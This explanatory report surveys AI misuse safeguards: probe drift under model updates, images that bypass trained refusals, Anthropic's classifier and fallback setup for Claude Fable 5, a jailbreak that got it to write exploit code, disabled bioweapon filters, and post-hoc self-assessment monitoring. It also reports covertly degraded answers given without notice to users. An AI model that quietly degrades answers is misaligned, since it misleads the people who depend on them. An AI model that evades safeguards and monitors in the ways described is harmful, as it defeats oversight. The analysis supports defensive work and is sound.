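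This drift can make an old probe less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe, including ones for harmful requests and for personal information, and measured how often each ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, this figure fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. It rarely fell that much after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Probes for personal information were affected most. The most stable kind is called "refusal-compliance", but it isn't a refusal-based detector, because its labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe or only looks unsafe. Using unlabeled prompts to map the new activations back onto the old ones fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

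A probe can also rank prompts correctly but misclassify some of them because its cut-off is out of date. If a model update adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but some harmless prompts that were just below the cut-off move above it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, saw one probe's false positive rate rise from 1% to 15% this way. In another case, detection fell from 74% to 37% although the ranking was almost as good as before. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts restores the false positive rate, so the repair is easy if the developer knows that the model has changed.

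These tests all concern detectors that read activations. No published study seems to have tested a detector that samples refusals, such as Gradient Cuff, on the same model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning reduced the chance of refusing some request to 10%, Gradient Cuff's majority vote over ten answers would block it about once in 7,000 tries. Its second check might do better, since it looks for refusals of slightly altered prompts, and PING shows that fine-tuned agents can still refuse if something triggers a refusal. This test would be worth running because a company that fine-tunes a model with such a detector in place may lose both the model's own refusals and the detector that relies on them.

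### Refusals that images fail to trigger

A model can also lose protection when it gains a new kind of input. Developers often add images to a language model by attaching a component that converts pictures into the form the model receives words in. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 972 harmful requests, once as text and once as text with an image. Adding the image reduced refusals in every model, for example from 82% to 50% on Qwen2.5-VL, from 83% to 57% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 42% to under 1% on LLaVA. GPT-5.4-mini judged 97% of the pairs to have the same intent, so the image versions weren't simply less clear.

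To find out whether the refusal mechanism was missing or just inactive, the researchers derived a refusal direction from text prompts alone and pushed the activations of harmless image prompts along it in four open models. The models refused 68% to 92% of these prompts, compared with at most 18% after an equal push in the opposite direction or at right angles. The mechanism learned from text therefore still works with images, but harmful image prompts often don't get far enough along the direction to trigger it. On Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text prompts reached the point where refusals begin, while only 43% of the image versions did.

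MMAligner corrects this with a small update to the weights, trained on 200 pairs of prompts. It moves harmful image prompts just past the refusal point and keeps harmless ones where they were. The models refused between 25% and 61% of new harmful prompts before the update and at least 99% after it. LLaVA's starting figure was 25% here but under 1% in the first test, so the two tests probably counted refusals differently. Refusals of jailbreaks rose to between 97% and 100%. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by less than 2%, but these benchmarks are a weak test of over-refusal on sensitive pictures.

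External guards look much less effective than MMAligner in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, largely because it counts refusals. A guard called MLLM-P checks answers and corrects the unsafe ones, so it doesn't need to refuse. With it, the models refused only 56% to 74% of harmful prompts, but a separate classifier judged 96% to 99% of their answers harmless, which is close to MMAligner's result.

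The MMAligner paper's better argument for a built-in correction is that someone who holds a model's weights can remove an external guard. But that person can also fine-tune the model. MMAligner's correction is a small update, like the one in Llama 3 that fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations erased, and neither of the paper's two adaptive attacks involved further training.

### What is left in each setting

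| Setting | The model's own refusals | External classifier | Refusal-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, used as sold | Intact | Stays in place | Keeps its signal |
| Closed model, fine-tuned by a customer | May weaken | Stays in place | Probably weakens with the refusals |
| Open weights, well-meaning operator | May weaken if fine-tuned | Works if the operator installs it | Needs an operator who installs it and a model that still refuses |
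| Open weights, operator who wants harmful help | Removable | Removable | Removable |
| New kind of input | Present but often not triggered | Works if it can read the new input | Probably misses what fails to trigger refusals |

When customers fine-tune a closed model, the developer still runs the service, so it can keep an external classifier in front of every version, add safety examples to the customer's data and reset the cut-off of any probe. Only the classifier doesn't depend on what the fine-tuning did to the model, which makes it the natural substitute safeguard. But the weak results for Llama Guard 3 on code tasks show that the classifier has to suit the customer's work.

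A developer that releases open weights can rely only on the safeguards in the weights themselves, which is one reason Artificial Analysis tests such models without classifiers. A well-meaning operator can do more, such as repair a weakened model. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction from the original model and package it as a small add-on for its derivatives. On the Llama derivatives, the add-on raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost (a figure that includes the base model). On Qwen derivatives, safety gains came with larger increases in over-refusal or larger losses in general ability. An operator can remove the add-on as easily as attach it, so it doesn't protect against someone who wants the harmful answers.

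Refusal-based detectors are the most vulnerable to these changes because they need a model that still tends to refuse and an operator willing to run them. A probe for harm may not be a reliable replacement on new kinds of input, either. In the image tests, harmful and harmless prompts lay much closer together along the refusal direction than they did as text, so a developer would have to train and test the probe on images before relying on it.

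## Records from deployed systems

A company that runs its own model can screen traffic with classifiers and see how they perform in real use. Since June 2026, Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its deployed safeguards, including their failures. Unlike benchmarks, these accounts cover real users and attackers. But Anthropic is writing about its own products, and it can count only the misuse it has noticed.

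### One model in two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Both use the same underlying model. According to the launch announcement, Fable 5 runs with a new set of classifiers, while Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity ones. For approved biologists, the company planned to turn off the biology and chemistry classifiers and keep the cybersecurity ones on.

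The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's early data, this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The 5% figure counts every session with at least one flag, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate for the latest Constitutional Classifiers, which counted single requests. If every session had 20 requests and each flagged session had one flag, 5% of sessions would mean about one request in 400. Some of the flags were correct, but Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so many of the flagged requests must have been harmless.

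Selling one model in two versions is practical only if the restrictions are outside its weights. If training had taught the model to refuse all penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), Mythos 5 would refuse it too, and network defenders would need a separately trained model. So in subjects where some customers should get help and others shouldn't, the classifiers presumably have to replace trained refusals. Safety training can then handle requests that Anthropic wants to deny to everyone.

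It is hard to tell how well the model refuses harmful requests on its own, because the launch announcement gives no refusal rate with its classifiers off. An automated assessment found that Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes cooperating with misuse, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Most of the announcement's results are for the model and classifiers together. For example, an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly worded and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

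In a more informative test of the classifiers, Anthropic turned off the fallback, so that flagged requests failed, and gave Fable 5 a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. The model made no progress on any of them, though nobody in this test was trying to evade the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty tried to evade them and found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

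The fallback makes a false positive much less annoying, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. But a harmful request that the classifier flags also goes to Opus 4.8, which has to refuse it, trigger its own safeguards or be unable to help much. A fallback therefore depends more on trained refusals than an outright block does, although those refusals come from a different model.

### The June bypass and the safety margin

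Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

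Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but the classifiers still let through requests that Anthropic wanted them to stop.

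Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. It reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

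Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, with clearly harmful ones scoring about 80 and ambiguous ones starting at 60. A cut-off of 60 would block both kinds. Lowering it to 40 would also block everything from 40 to 60, most of which is harmless.

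Suppose a jailbreak lowers scores by 25 points. A clearly harmful request drops from 80 to 55, which would get past a cut-off of 60 but not one of 40. With the cut-off at 40, the jailbreak lets through only requests that would normally score between 40 and 65, which are harmless or at most ambiguous. Anthropic interprets the jailbreaks reported by the end of June this way, as letting through requests within the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. A jailbreak that lowered scores by more than 40 points would still let through the request that scored 80.

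Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. In a later post, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and explains how it wants the classifiers to handle each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
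| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second and third rows are the difficult ones because the same request can come from a security professional or a criminal, and the classifier can't verify who is asking. Access controls can verify this to some extent, so the company treats them as a separate safeguard alongside classifiers, safety training and later monitoring.

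Anthropic described what the June bypass gave access to as routine defensive work. That description fits finding the vulnerabilities, which other models could also do, but writing exploit code looks more like the high-risk category. Anthropic's stronger argument is that much weaker models could write the same code.

That argument is now part of a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much ability it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds no ability is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would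 have been serious, but it would be rated 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and when a government should intervene, but it is less useful for comparing detectors. A classifier could miss every attempt and still produce only zero ratings if the model behind it was no better than competing models.

### Narrowing the biology safeguards

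Fable 5's launch safeguards were broadest in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough for a model that could help with real laboratory research. It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries going to a weaker model, rather than delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

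On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower version that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. After the update, Fable 5 could interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help students and clinicians with many more questions.

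Professional research is still largely off limits. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5, which has replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic defends this on the grounds that legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. Scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

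The update illustrates Kim and colleagues' argument for modular safeguards in robots. In two months, Anthropic changed which questions Fable 5 would answer by retraining a small classifier instead of the model.

The update's effect on security is less clear. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. The 85% fall could come from distinguishing medicine from weapons research more accurately, or from flagging less of both. The detailed rewriting suggests that the better distinction accounts for much of the fall. To confirm this, Anthropic would need to publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions each let through.

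Anthropic has continued to sell public and restricted versions of the same generation. On September 1, it released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with adjusted safety interventions, and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A separate verification programme gives life scientists access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

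### Interventions that users can't see

Fable 5 tells users when another model has answered, but one of its original restrictions applied without notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model as giving degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10, a day after the launch, that the company had backed down.

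The objection is strong because hiding the intervention makes each false positive more harmful and harder to find. If users know that a classifier has misjudged their request, they can go to another model or report the mistake, which helps the developer correct the classifier. If they don't know that they were given a deliberately worse answer, they may assume it is the best the model can do and rely on it in their work.

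Secrecy also has an advantage, because attackers who see a block learn that their attempt failed, which helps them improve the next one. But a developer can get much of this advantage by keeping only the flag secret. The model answers as usual, and the system records that the conversation looked suspicious. A user who is wrongly flagged still gets a proper answer.

Hidden flags reduce privacy. For models as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks show up only across many requests. It has promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases.

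### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, revealed that a large amount of traffic had not passed through the company's classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic first used these classifiers to guard a model in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers.

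The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the model with the filters off and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly, and Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

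The cause was a setting for internal use that turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so the company had no record to alert it. Because one setting disabled both layers, their failures on this traffic were almost perfectly correlated, in terms of the earlier formula, even though monitoring can in principle catch what a classifier misses. No test of the classifiers themselves would have revealed this problem.

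After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in everything the contractors and staff had written on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few that might have had both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

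Claude still had its safety training throughout this period, but the review offers little evidence that the training was enough, mainly because hardly anyone seems to have tried to get dangerous help. Suppose one contractor in 100,000 wanted to build a weapon. The expected number among 50,000 contractors would be 0.5, with about a 60% chance that there were none. If there were none, the review would have found no misuse even if Claude had answered every question. A test of safety training needs harmful attempts, no matter how much harmless traffic it includes.

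The 378 red-teaming conversations do contain attempts, so if Anthropic counted how often Claude gave real help in them, the result would be much better evidence about its training than the 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports findings on whether anyone misused the model, not on how well it resisted.

The review could also have missed disguised requests, because a disguise good enough to get an answer from one Claude model might also have kept another from flagging the request. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and its argument doesn't rely on safety training. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist, and it has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

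A second incident on the same platforms involved a stronger model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outsider's tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

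Both incidents support keeping safety training, but they don't support relying on it alone. An employee can disable a classifier by mistake, and an intruder can find a route around it. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they were present, though possibly weak, in every one of those exchanges.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. All but one of the cases in its September threat report (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt at distillation. We would expect this if Fable 5's safeguards worked, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two of those nine months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic found.

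Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment, a newer method for finding misuse in which Claude judges each conversation right after answering. On Claude Fable 5, its detection rate was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, with 1% false positives. These figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't affect them.

The assessment takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few words. A Chinese press summary, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

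The same article describes how Anthropic trained Claude to do this. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was given the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Claude learned to produce these assessments, but the training ignored the harmful conversations so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments for six qualities, including correct flags, correct categories of harm and a priority close to the one the stronger model gave.

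Two results suggest that Claude uses its general understanding of harm instead of a list of known cases. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. Detection also improved with model size. At the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%.

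Wei and colleagues recommended that a safeguard be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Self-assessment does this automatically because the model is its own safeguard, but the safeguard is then no longer independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model may be less able to follow a conversation, but it has not been exposed to the persuasion that worked on the main model. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help, asking Claude whether anything was wrong assumes that it can judge the conversation outside the attacker's framing.

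Studies of model internals give some reason to think it often can, because the internal signal of harm often survives a jailbreak or appears during the answer, and a later assessment could use that signal. Disguised requests produce little of this signal, so O'Shei's objection probably holds for them.

Anthropic's own test of using self-assessment to block attacks live also supports the objection. According to 凤凰网, attackers succeeded 79% of the time without it and 54% with it. If it had caught 78% of successful attacks, their success rate would have fallen to about 17%. The article attributes the poor result to attackers seeing each block and trying again. That is surely part of the explanation, but attackers may also have succeeded with the conversations that Claude was least able to judge.

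Anthropic therefore doesn't use self-assessment to block requests. Every night, its systems group the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to a safety team. This is a much better use of an imperfect detector. If misuse is rare, most individual flags will be wrong even with a false positive rate of 1%. But over 1,000 conversations, an ordinary account would collect about 10 mistaken flags, while an abusive account would collect about 50 even if a jailbreak hid 95% of its conversations from Claude's assessment.

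The calculation assumes that mistaken flags are spread evenly over users, but a security researcher or a toxicologist will collect far more of them than a person asking for recipes. Someone still has to read a user's conversations before suspending the account.

Self-assessment has found serious misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that a single customer committed over 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic passed on to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group that was using Claude to automate investment scams. Both cases involved large-scale misuse, which gives a detector many chances to catch it. They show that self-assessment adds something to the other detectors, but not that it can recognise a skilled jailbreak that has just worked on Claude.

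Detection after the fact also comes too late for some harms. A scam needs thousands of conversations, so detecting it after the first hundred prevents most of the damage. If someone gets usable instructions for a nerve agent in a single conversation, flagging it that evening may help the police, but the person already has the instructions. For weapons, Anthropic still needs a safeguard that acts before or during the answer. O'Shei likewise recommends combining self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's own reasoning can't override.

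### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI uses the same broad layers, which its account of the Astra model lists as trained refusals, classifiers that guard the whole system, and offline detection followed by action against abusers. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on the classifiers. It added some that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse, and used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks that the system should defend against.

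OpenAI put more effort into Astra's own refusals. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 has no comparable figure, so this is the clearest recent evidence from a deployed system that safety training can still become much more robust.

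OpenAI's training cut the share of jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse from 41% to 8.5%, but that drop doesn't measure how much safer the whole system became. If the classifiers miss 5% of these jailbreaks, and their misses are independent of the model's, the share that gets past both falls from about 2.1% to 0.4%. But if the model answers everything that the classifiers miss, that share is 5% both before and after, because the training improved the model only on jailbreaks that the classifiers were already stopping.

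OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's wider safeguards for a model from research to public release. OpenAI relies on isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment when customers use it. These safeguards are partly meant for what models may do on their own initiative, which a jailbreak detector doesn't address.

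Monitoring is the broadest of these safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, and every internal use that involves tools. The company tightened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. Anthropic's contractor gap also arose on systems it had not treated as a source of risk. In both cases, the public faced stricter safeguards than people and systems closer to the company did.

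The two companies differ most in how they treat requests that are safe from some people and dangerous from others. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that it can switch off for approved customers, while a weaker model answers everyone else. OpenAI also varies its safeguards by user and treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. But making exceptions for trusted users gets harder as a company trains more refusals into the model itself.
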